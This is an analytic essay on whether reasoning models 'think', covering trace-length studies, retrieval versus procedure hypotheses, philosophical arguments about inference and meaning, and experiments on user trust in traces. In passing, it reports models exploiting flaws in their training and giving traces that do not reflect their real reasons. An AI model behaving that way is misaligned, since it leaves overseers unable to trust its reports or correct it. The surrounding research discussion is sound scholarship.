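In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes like those of Valmeekam and colleagues, and also found that trace length closely followed the length of the A* search only on mazes of the type used in training. On mazes with no walls, the model solved 5 of 100 and often wrote far more than the search needed. They conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs.

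De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that models' traces tended to be longer on problems that people took longer to answer. This finding and the maze result can both be true. The maze model was trained only on mazes of one type, whereas a large language model is trained on a huge number of solutions by people, who write more about problems that take them longer. On ordinary problems, human response time, the number of steps needed and the length of written solutions mostly rise together, so trace length can track all three. They don't rise together on the wall-free mazes, which are easy for a person but unlike anything in the model's training data.

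A model may take more steps on problems that take people longer because it needs them for the same reason people do, or because it has learned how long solutions to such problems usually are. The link with human solving times therefore doesn't show that the model detects how hard a problem is. Researchers would need problems that look difficult but take few steps, or the reverse, to separate these explanations.

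Newer models also don't always write less when they fail. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for GPT-5 on logic puzzles, with five instances at each level. Two of the puzzles show opposite patterns:

| Puzzle | Result | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | Solved | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Galaxies | Average tokens | 8,991 | 21,186 | 17,833 | 5,402 |
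| Keen | Solved | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Keen | Average tokens | 2,319 | 5,098 | 13,840 | 40,030 |

On Galaxies, GPT-5's output shrank as accuracy fell, as in Apple's study, but on Keen it nearly tripled at the level where the model solved nothing. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement in long tasks, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most on the group of questions it answered least accurately. Raising its effort from low to max left overall accuracy at about 56 per cent. At least on this task, the model did not shorten its traces on the hardest questions, which fits Bubeck's claim, but the extra tokens did not help.

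### A general procedure or approximate retrieval?

One explanation of the successes is that training has given the models general procedures, such as trying a case, checking it and going back, which they can apply to any problem with clear rules. On this account, the models fail when they make a mistake in applying a procedure or when a problem needs more steps than they will write.

Kambhampati's rival hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a thinking model has absorbed many worked solutions, and its intermediate tokens help it retrieve them. It combines pieces of them into a plausible answer, which a checker can then confirm in mathematics and code. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that most of the time models "probably are not learning the algorithm". He calls the limit of the steps a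 model has learned to follow its "inference horizon", and thinks Apple's puzzles exposed it. Newer models have extended this horizon, but unevenly.

He argues that, because of how developers train language models, describing the steps to a solution is much harder for them than guessing the solution. That may be true of a question with a well-known answer, but it is false for the cup game. The small transformers in Li and colleagues' experiments learned to write each arrangement, but could do little better than chance when giving the final one directly.

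The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Change to the problem | If the model has a general procedure | If it relies on approximate retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| More steps of the same kind | Accuracy falls as slips add up, at a steady rate per step | Accuracy falls faster beyond the lengths common in training |
| A new wording with the same logic | Little change | A drop, especially if the wording is rare |
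| Unfamiliar rules, explained in full | The model can follow them | The model falls back on similar problems it knows |
| The algorithm included in the prompt | A gain, if the model didn't already know it | Little gain without many examples of its use |

The evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4's near-perfect results on chains of 1,024 links suggest that it follows a procedure, but its 29-point drop between two equivalent wordings at 2,048 links looks more like retrieval. Apple found that giving models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help, but this result is ambiguous because they already knew the algorithm. The same result on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, fits retrieval better, though a model that kept making mistakes while carrying out the steps would also fail.

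Unfamiliar games provide another test. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models had to work out the rules of new games by playing them. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but didn't commit to it, and kept treating the game as if it might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. Falling back on known games is what we would expect from a model that relies on retrieval. But people also compare new games with old ones, and newer models have since done far better on this benchmark.

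The approximate retrieval hypothesis is hard to refute because a problem can count as close to the training data if the model succeeds and too far away if it fails. The hypothesis makes a testable prediction only when someone measures that distance before seeing the result. Palod and colleagues could measure it because they had made all the training data themselves, but nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can do so for those models.

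The difference between the hypotheses also shrinks as the retrieved pieces get smaller. A model that retrieves the whole solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle is remembering an answer, but one that retrieves only the rule for the next move and applies it at each of the 1,023 moves is carrying out the algorithm, wherever it learned the rule.

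## What would a machine have to do to count as thinking?

A pocket calculator carries out algorithms correctly, but few people would say it thinks. So showing that a model follows a general procedure doesn't establish the mental claim from the first section, that the model has thoughts. That claim depends on what thinking requires, which philosophers dispute.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about behaviour. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the computer could pass for the person. Rapaport (2026) defends this move in *Has AI Succeeded?*, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He also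 points out that the result depends on the judge. Someone having a friendly chat may accept a language model as intelligent, while an expert probing for weaknesses may not.

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that behaviour isn't enough to show understanding. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book that told him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that came in. His replies would convince Chinese speakers outside that he knew the language, but he would not understand a word. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, he argued, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and still not understand. The same issue arises for a thinking model,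 where the whole loop of passes and text might understand even if a single pass doesn't.

### Thinking without consciousness

If you try to remember a name and give up, it may come to you an hour later. Your mind seems to have kept working on it unconsciously. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) accordingly assume in *How LLMs Might Think* that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. On this assumption, a model could think without having any experiences, and evidence that it thinks would not be evidence that it is conscious.

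Searle later disputed the assumption, holding that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Unlike the forgotten name, a state of a machine that can never be conscious fails that test.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) offers a way around this dispute. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers defines a looser category that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat belongs in it, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This lets researchers describe an AI system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. But if a thermostat qualifies, having such states can't be enough for thinking. Much of the debate is therefore about what a system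 does with them, particularly how it gets from one to the next.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT makes these transitions in the wrong way:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. In Gottlieb and colleagues' version of the argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. For example, "It rained all night" confirms "The ground is wet".

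Stoljar and Zhang present the first premise as generally true, which allows for the many psychological experiments in which people make systematic mistakes. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. It might see rain and conclude that four is an odd number, then see a cat and conclude that it is Tuesday. They say it would be better to assume that such a thing isn't a thinker at all.

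The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that its evidence consists of statistical patterns among tokens. If it concluded that the ground is wet, it would be inferring a claim about the ground from a fact about English text, namely that "wet" often follows certain other words. Philosophers call this confusing use and mention, as when someone concludes that Paris is small because the word "Paris" has only five letters.

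ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct. Stoljar and Zhang think this does little to support the view that ChatGPT thinks, since it would be reasoning only about tokens. But by their own definition, a system that reasons correctly about tokens is rational, so their argument would no longer show that ChatGPT doesn't think, only that it thinks about nothing but tokens.

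Facts about text can also be evidence about the world. If hundreds of independent reports describe wet ground after rain, a reader who has never been outside has good reason to believe that rain makes the ground wet. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the reader knows the reports are reports, whereas ChatGPT has only patterns in text. So the second premise depends on whether a model's internal states represent anything besides text.

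### Are bad inferences still inferences?

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that something is irrational only if it makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a form of thinking. They conclude that anything irrational thinks. The second claim is the one that needs defending. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still regards it as an inference, so an incorrect inference isn't like counterfeit money, which isn't money at all.

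If ChatGPT fails to be rational because it reasons badly, it is still a thinker. A rock doesn't reason at all, which Gottlieb and colleagues call being arational. They add that some arational things might still think, if some thinking doesn't involve inference.

Stoljar and Zhang have a good reply, which is that the pupil's mistake counts as an inference partly because the pupil gets many other inferences right. If a system never got one right, there might be no reason to call any of its transitions inferences. This fits interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if the best way to explain its behaviour is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Stoljar and Zhang could then accept that every irrational thing thinks, and say that ChatGPT is not even irrational. The argument would still need the second premise, but a model's answers to everyday questions seem mostly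 reasonable.

### Two kinds of transition

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models have mental states that represent the world, and move from one to another, those moves are probably all associations. In an association, one mental state triggers another through a learned link, as "salt" may make you think of pepper without giving you a reason to believe anything about pepper. They count association as thinking because people say things like "That made me think of lawyers".

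They tell the two kinds apart by what can change them. Someone who vomits after eating poisoned fish may feel sick at the smell of that fish for years, even knowing that the poison was to blame. Reasons don't break the link, but two kinds of conditioning can:

- Extinction weakens a link by presenting one item repeatedly without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell will stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes.
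- Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the response, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.

Unlike an association, an inference can respond directly to reasons. If you conclude that the ground is wet because it rained, then learn that a roof covers it, you can drop the conclusion at once. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose that a transition is probably an association if only extinction or counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change it. They apply this test to four ways of changing a language model.

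| Change | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and stops doing so | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning | Human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Adjusting settings such as temperature | The answer "France" becomes "In France" | Indirect, like putting electrodes in a brain |
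| Conversation | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational change |

Their treatment of training confuses how a system learns with what it learns. A child who gets good marks for correct long division is also rewarded, but may learn a rule. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic by gradually adjusting the models' weights. The models then solved longer problems than any in training, a result that links between particular items can't easily explain.

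Gottlieb and colleagues can reply that a system with a rule should respond to reasons as well as rewards, but their case then depends on conversation. They accept that association and inference may not be sharply distinct, and they offer the test only as evidence.

### Can a conversation give a model a reason?

Models can learn from examples in a prompt. If the prompt says that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, a model may continue with 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association, especially if the model is applying the rule y = 2x + 1. They nevertheless argue that it is not a response to reasons:

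1. To change a thinker's mind rationally, a consideration has to be the reason the thinker acts on. Being healthy is a reason to eat vegetables, but someone may eat them only to please their parents.
2. A thinker can act on a reason only by believing it.
3. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network.
4. Conversation doesn't change the weights.

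The third step is the weakest. Chalmers, whom they cite for it, distinguishes beliefs you hold even when asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements you are making now. He says a network's weights would encode the beliefs and its activations the judgements. Gottlieb and colleagues define thoughts to include both. Activations change during a conversation, so a model could form a judgement and act on it without any change to its weights. People with severe amnesia can't store new lasting beliefs, but they can follow an argument while it is in front of them.

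It also matters whether the supposed thinker is the underlying model or one running copy of it. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly mean the model, and hope the choice makes no difference. But while all copies share the same weights, each conversation has its own context window and activations. If the thinker is the running copy, something in it may have changed even though the weights are frozen.

They also consider whether a message rationally redirects the network's attention. They use the philosopher Susanna Siegel's theory that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. To apply that theory, researchers would first have to know whether the model makes inferences, so they can't use attention to test for inference. This isn't evidence that the model doesn't make inferences.

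A prompt can also change a model's predictions in the way evidence should. If 1, 2 and 3 give 3, 5 and 7, the rule could be 2x + 1, or the outputs could be the odd primes in order. Adding that 4 gives 9 rules out the primes, so the prediction for 5 should move from 13 to 11. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses a proof by Xie and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, an ideal predictor trained on text from several random processes will treat a prompt as evidence about which process produced it and update as probability theory requires. Experiments on artificial text supported the result, but it doesn't extend to every prompt in ordinary language. Correct updating also doesn't show what the model understands about the subject.

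### Is 91 prime?

The best candidate for a model that gives itself a reason is a trace that corrects itself. Suppose a model has to say whether 91 is prime, which means that no whole number divides it except 1 and 91. It writes:

"91 is odd, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it, so 91 is prime. Wait, 7 × 13 = 91. So 91 is not prime."

It then answers "No". If we read the trace as reasoning, it contains a bad inference followed by a good one. To show that 91 is prime, the model had to rule out every prime up to the square root of 91, which is about 9.5, so it also needed to check 7. The second inference is good because the equation entails that 91 is not prime. Whether this last step is an inference at all depends on which account of inference we use, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three.

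The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion. The word "so" in the trace expresses that relation, but a model could write "so" out of habit. Boghossian doesn't require a thought about one's own thoughts, so it might be enough for the model to treat the equation as support in other ways, such as by withdrawing the conclusion if someone showed that the multiplication was wrong. Boghossian's defenders could object that taking is something a thinker does and is responsible for, and that a disposition to revise text doesn't meet that standard. If the model does meet the condition, its first step is also an inference, because a thinker can meet the condition even when the premises don't support the conclusion.

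Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less reflection. They count a transition as an inference if both states have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the system links them because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes. The rule here would be that if n = a × b, and a and b are whole numbers greater than 1, n is not prime. The rule applies whatever the numbers are, even if the premise is false. If a researcher changed the equation to "7 × 13 = 97", a system following the rule would conclude that 97 is not prime, even though it is. A model that did not reach this conclusion might have noticed the bad multiplication or remembered that 97 is prime, so failing the test would be weaker evidence against inference than passing would be for it.

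On this account, a system can have a rule and still break it often, because the rule describes what the system would do if it made no slips. Gottlieb and colleagues cite some evidence that transformers lack the required structure, including a study suggesting that they don't bind values to variables such as the rule's a, b and n. On the other side, Chalmers mentions research into how networks might bind concepts such as "Australia" and "hot" into "Australia is hot". The question is open, and more study of activations could help answer it.

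Cameron Buckner's standard is the least demanding, because he wants an account that also covers infants and animals. Lions usually avoid giraffes, which can kill with a kick, but one population has learned to attack giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed. For Buckner, a lioness there makes an inference when she recognizes a situation as similar to earlier ones and acts on that judgement, even if she is wrong because the sand is too thin to hold the giraffe. By this standard, the model could make an inference just by recognizing "7 × 13 = 91" as similar to other factorizations that settled whether a number was prime. Critics can say that this makes inference too easy. Buckner accepts that inference is a refined form of association, so on his account the model's transitions could be both associative and inferences.

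On a purely associative explanation, the model follows "7 × 13 = 91" with "not prime" because the two often appear together in training text. That is plausible for 91, a popular example of a number that looks prime but isn't. A less familiar case, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633, would be a better test. If the model concludes just as reliably that 8,633 is not prime, a link between those particular numbers and "not prime" can't explain it. A link between the general form "a × b = n" and "n is not prime" could, but that link would function as a rule.

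Whether the trace is a counterexample to Gottlieb and colleagues depends on why the answer changed. To find out, researchers could replace the equation with something true but irrelevant, such as "7 × 12 = 84", or with "Many people say 91 is not prime". If only a real factorization changes the answer, the model is responding to the sentence's meaning and to whether it supports the conclusion. If the remark about other people changes the answer just as often, the trace is poor evidence of reasoning. Earlier experiments are a reason for caution, because models often followed a professor's supposed opinion and many written steps made no difference to the answer.

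Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that even a successful test leaves the model unchanged, because it may start a new conversation with the same mistake. That is true, but people also repeat mistakes they have corrected before. Gottlieb and colleagues use "changing a transition" to mean breaking the tendency to go from one state to another, and the equation has done that within this conversation.

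They could also say that part of the system makes the inference, not the system itself. When a person sees, for example, the early visual system works out distances from ambiguous signals, but the person doesn't. This reply is harder to apply to a thinking model, because the whole loop has to produce the equation as text and then use it in later passes.

### Do the outputs mean anything?

All of this assumes that the sentences in the trace mean something. If "7 × 13 = 91" has no meaning, it can't support a conclusion. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the words have a literal meaning only if whatever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

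Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing it is the animal. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention settles what "bat" means. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages. The intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

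Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training teaches the network to predict tokens. The same kind of network can also be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as standing for language. In their view, readers supply an "ersatz meaning". If an ant crawling in sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence, people will read it as one, although the ant has asserted nothing. People can still learn something true by reading a model's output this way.

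The point about "bat" holds only until attention brings in the earlier words. After that, the activations for "bat" can differ between "The cave was home to a bat" and "The cricketer picked up a bat". The network therefore has information about which meaning fits, though this alone doesn't show that it intends either.

Other philosophers deny that a model needs intentions of its own for its words to refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker's words can get their meaning from how other people have used them. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to refer to him, and a model trained on other people's text could do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking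 about the emperor when you use it. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would be so slight that it is unclear why a model couldn't have it.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. But a copier preserves the meaning of one existing text, while a model produces new sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on the same strings from that community would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the difference in meaning would have no effect on the model. Those who think that meaning depends on a speaker's surroundings would accept this and say the same is true of people. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, someone on a distant planet is just like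 you inside but means a different liquid by "water".

Mathematics is a difficult case for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On one view, a word such as "and" gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, and "prime" might too. They reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure as the rules for "and" without meaning anything, so the structure gives "and" a meaning only if it connects meaningful statements. That seems right for words like "bat" and "briefcase", but it is less clear that "prime" needs more than its place in arithmetic, since nobody has had causal contact with a prime number.

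### What the activations represent

A system could have thoughts even if its public words lacked meaning, so some philosophers look at the activations directly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect five conditions that different theories place on mental representations:

- They carry information about the world.
- They help to cause the system's behaviour.
- They take part in familiar patterns of reasoning.
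- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through a process of selection, such as evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Their main example for the first is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but the network learned to produce mostly legal moves. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

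This matters for Stoljar and Zhang's second premise, because training on tokens produced states that track what the tokens describe. But the list of moves in an Othello game fully determines the board, while no amount of text guarantees that the ground outside is wet. Carrying information is also a weak condition, since thermometers meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that not every effect represents its cause. Goldstein and Levinstein can answer that the five conditions together are much harder to meet and cover most of what leading theories require of people.

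Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for such dispositions, some of it from games, suggestive but inconclusive. Stability matters because if a model calls 91 prime under one wording and not prime under another, it is hard to say what it believes. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times, and that a model that stably gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. He adds that people also give many wrong answers and still count as believers.

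### Thinking out loud and inner speech

Chalmers considers a model's traces at least analogous to a person "thinking out loud", because in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. Systems such as Quiet-STaR, which use intermediate steps without displaying them, remind him of inner speech. But because traces are often unfaithful and incomplete, he doesn't treat them as a record of the model's thoughts.

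Inner speech is the silent use of language in one's mind. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) describes it as central to planning and reasoning, and reports that people who use it more tend to be better at monitoring their reasoning and catching mistakes. A long or dense line of reasoning overloads a person's working memory. A language model's reasoning trace largely avoids this limit because the context window holds thousands of tokens word for word.

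Some evidence from DeepSeek-R1 seems to support the comparison with human thought. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the model on two kinds of sentences that people find hard to process. One kind leads readers into a wrong first interpretation, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The other sounds fine but makes no sense, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have". R1's traces were longer for these sentences than for ordinary ones. But many traces for ordinary sentences ran to about 1,000 tokens, and many others to about 3,000. A person understands an ordinary sentence almost at once, so R1 resembles people only in which sentences take more processing.

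The comparison also leaves open whether the text is thought or only helps with a calculation. The beads of an abacus store intermediate results, but nobody calls them thoughts. A defender could reply that, as Chalmers and Andy Clark argued in 1998, a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it as others rely on memory. A thinking model relies on its trace even more heavily, because text is all it needs to carry over from one pass to the next. However, the notebook's owner already has a mind for the notebook to extend, and whether a model has one is the point in dispute.

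*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also compares people with models on the grounds that both do a great deal of processing in parallel and then produce a sequential account. The paper warns against concluding from such similarities that models think as people do. If the comparison is sound, though, a trace doesn't have to show all the processing to play the part that inner speech plays in people, because inner speech doesn't show it all either.

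### "It only predicts the next token"

The common argument that language models can't think because they only predict the next token is an example of what Raphaël Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude from a true description of a system at one level that no other description can also be true. Brain cells only exchange electrical and chemical signals, but it doesn't follow that people don't think. Gottlieb and colleagues explicitly reject the fallacy, although they doubt that models reason. Their thesis is about what kind of mental transition a model makes, and they say a system with only associations would still have a mind.

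A better version of the argument concerns the purpose of the training. If the network's only task is to continue text, nothing directly pushes it to represent the world or prefer the truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this point, saying that training rewards token prediction from start to finish. That is no longer accurate for thinking models, because outcome rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, not on how well the model imitates a text.

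*Language and Thought* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a very basic model of every kind of inference that people can express in language, since an argument's conclusion is one possible continuation of its text. It adds that merely continuing a sentence is not naturally called inference, and that neural networks have been weak at deduction.

A model doesn't necessarily reason just because its task can be done by reasoning. The correct continuation of "8,633 = 89 ×" is 97, and a system could predict that token by dividing, by trying numbers until one works, or by looking it up in a stored table.

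## Is "thinking" the right word?

Whether to call these models "thinking" is partly a separate question from whether they think, because a word can mislead people even when it is literally true, and a false one, such as "sunrise", can be harmless. The choice also depends on what people conclude from the word and how it influences what researchers do.

### Wishful mnemonics

The complaint goes back to *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, in which McDermott (1976) criticized his fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics" such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Mnemonics are names that remind programmers what each part of a program does. They don't affect how the program runs, but a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to show, and may mislead other people and most of all himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying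 to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later made wishful mnemonics the third in a list of fallacies about AI. The Quanta Magazine essay, whose author learned the phrase from Mitchell, applies it to "reasoning models", "chains of thought" and "thinking tokens".

Thinking models fit McDermott's description closely. DeepSeek put "think" in its tags before R1-Zero had learned to write a long trace, and Qwen 3's setting for turning on traces is called "enable_thinking". If Alibaba had called the setting G0034, developers could still report a measured rise in accuracy when it is on. But "the model spent longer on G0034, so its answer is more reliable" would no longer sound obvious, and someone would have to test it.

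Unlike the programs of 1976, a language model reads the words in its prompt, so a developer who replaced "think" with "G0034" in the instructions might get worse answers. But "think" can work well as an instruction even if it doesn't accurately describe what the model does.

### The case against the vocabulary

Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite McDermott, have made the most detailed case against calling intermediate tokens thoughts or reasoning. Their position paper first appeared in 2025, and they presented a revised version at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that this way of talking is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives people false confidence, and may be leading researchers in fruitless directions.

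The revised paper claims less than its title suggests. It accepts that people can read some passages in a trace as reasoning, but says that this may be an accident of training on human writing and that users can't rely on it. It also sets aside whether the reasoning is "human-like", which is hard to define, and asks whether a reader can follow the logic from the text to the answer.

The paper's project page makes the broader claim that if traces did the reasoning, models could not improve by training on wrong ones. That doesn't follow, because a model's ability to learn from wrong traces doesn't show whether it uses its own traces when it runs.

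The project page also lists terms to avoid and what to use instead:

| Avoid | Use instead |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Derivational trace, or intermediate tokens |
| Thinking trace, thoughts | Intermediate token sequence |
| Chain of thought, when it means reasoning | Intermediate token generation |
| The model is "thinking" | The model is generating intermediate tokens |

Models that use tools provide one practical argument for stricter terms. Researchers often use "thinking traces" for everything in the context window between question and answer, which can include the model's own notes, its requests to other programs and the results. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a request has to be in a form the receiving program can process and may do something irreversible, such as sending an email, whereas the notes don't have to make sense to anyone else. They cite a 2026 paper which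 concludes that AI systems for scientific research don't follow their own reasoning traces, but which uses "reasoning traces" to mean the tool requests and results. A reader could easily take this conclusion as evidence about the notes.

The charge that the vocabulary is wishful is largely fair as an account of how the names arose, since they came before most of the evidence. But a hopeful name can turn out to be accurate, so this charge can't settle much without the second charge.

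Hint tests and the study of how a model adds 36 and 59 give the critics good reason not to treat the text as a record of what happened inside the model. But the critics overstate the case that the content of the steps doesn't contribute to the answer. The evidence for that is much weaker. It comes mostly from small models trained on mazes, and the pattern reversed when the same laboratory used a pretrained language model. Kambhampati and colleagues also write that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. Feng and colleagues' proof about written arithmetic is such a theory, though it doesn't show that trained models work that way.

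The position paper's examples of fruitless research include work that treats the length of a trace as a measure of thinking effort. DeepSeek took the growth of R1-Zero's traces as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group argues that the training method favours longer text because it spreads the reward for the answer evenly over all the tokens. De Varda and colleagues compared trace length with human solving times, and the journal that published their study also published two critical replies. This part of the position paper's criticism is well founded, because the word "thinking" makes it natural to read length as effort, and in maze problems trace length tracked the work required only when the kind of maze was familiar.

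DeepSeek's effort to make R1's traces readable is a less convincing example. The position paper says that accuracy fell as a result. Accuracy did fall at first, but the finished R1 scored slightly higher on AIME than R1-Zero. The later training that raised the score included much besides readable traces, so the scores don't show how readability affected final accuracy.

Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that "we may be leaving some opportunities unexplored". The worry is that researchers who revere traces too much may overlook better ways to raise accuracy. But calling traces "thinking" has also led to useful work, because someone convinced that the text was meaningless would have had little reason to study it. Researchers ran hint tests to find out whether the text gave the model's real reasons, and by reading traces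 they caught models exploiting flaws in their training.

### Do traces make people trust wrong answers?

The charge of false confidence is about users, so testing it requires experiments on people. Kambhampati and colleagues cite one from their own group. They report that people who saw a trace or a summary became more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but the published numbers don't support this.

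Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe that experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. The researchers chose problems that most participants would understand but could not solve, and paid a bonus of 25 cents for each answer a participant correctly judged right or wrong. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

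| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted right answers more often. People who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. Only people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers, by about four points. Palod and colleagues write that traces increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but their table shows an increase only for right answers.

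The experiment is also too small to rule out that traces moderately raise or lower the acceptance of wrong answers. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups. The main text reports no significance tests.

Participants also said how familiar they were with each problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they correctly judged 58.9 per cent of the answers with the full trace and 46.7 per cent with no explanation. These subgroups are smaller, so the figures are even less certain, but they count against the fear that traces do most harm to people who can't check the answer themselves.

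Other results from the experiment also support the critics. After judging each answer, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they found a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 43.9 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer only 35.6 per cent of the time. A convincing trace may have persuaded them, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

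The ratings also show how poorly people can judge where an answer came from. People found the full trace helpful for this 56.5 per cent of the time, and the one-sided argument 83.0 per cent of the time. Yet the argument came from a model that had no part in producing the answer, so it could not have been a report of how R1 reached that answer. If companies show the explanations that users like best, those explanations may have no connection to the process users want to understand.

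Explanations can make people too trusting. Palod and colleagues summarize *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The study used general-knowledge questions and ordinary explanations instead of traces, but it suggests that a link people can follow may protect them from relying on wrong answers better than more text from the same model.

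### Do they see a mind?

Trusting an answer is different from believing that a machine has a mind. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied how people see a chatbot that displays "thinking" when they ask it for help. Each of the 234 participants told the chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a recent difficult feeling. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed 77 of them a statement about being caring and supportive, and 80 a statement about relying on expert knowledge, for five seconds. The other 77 saw no statement. The researchers had GPT-4o write the statements to order and used the same instructions for the advice in every group, so the statements weren't real traces.

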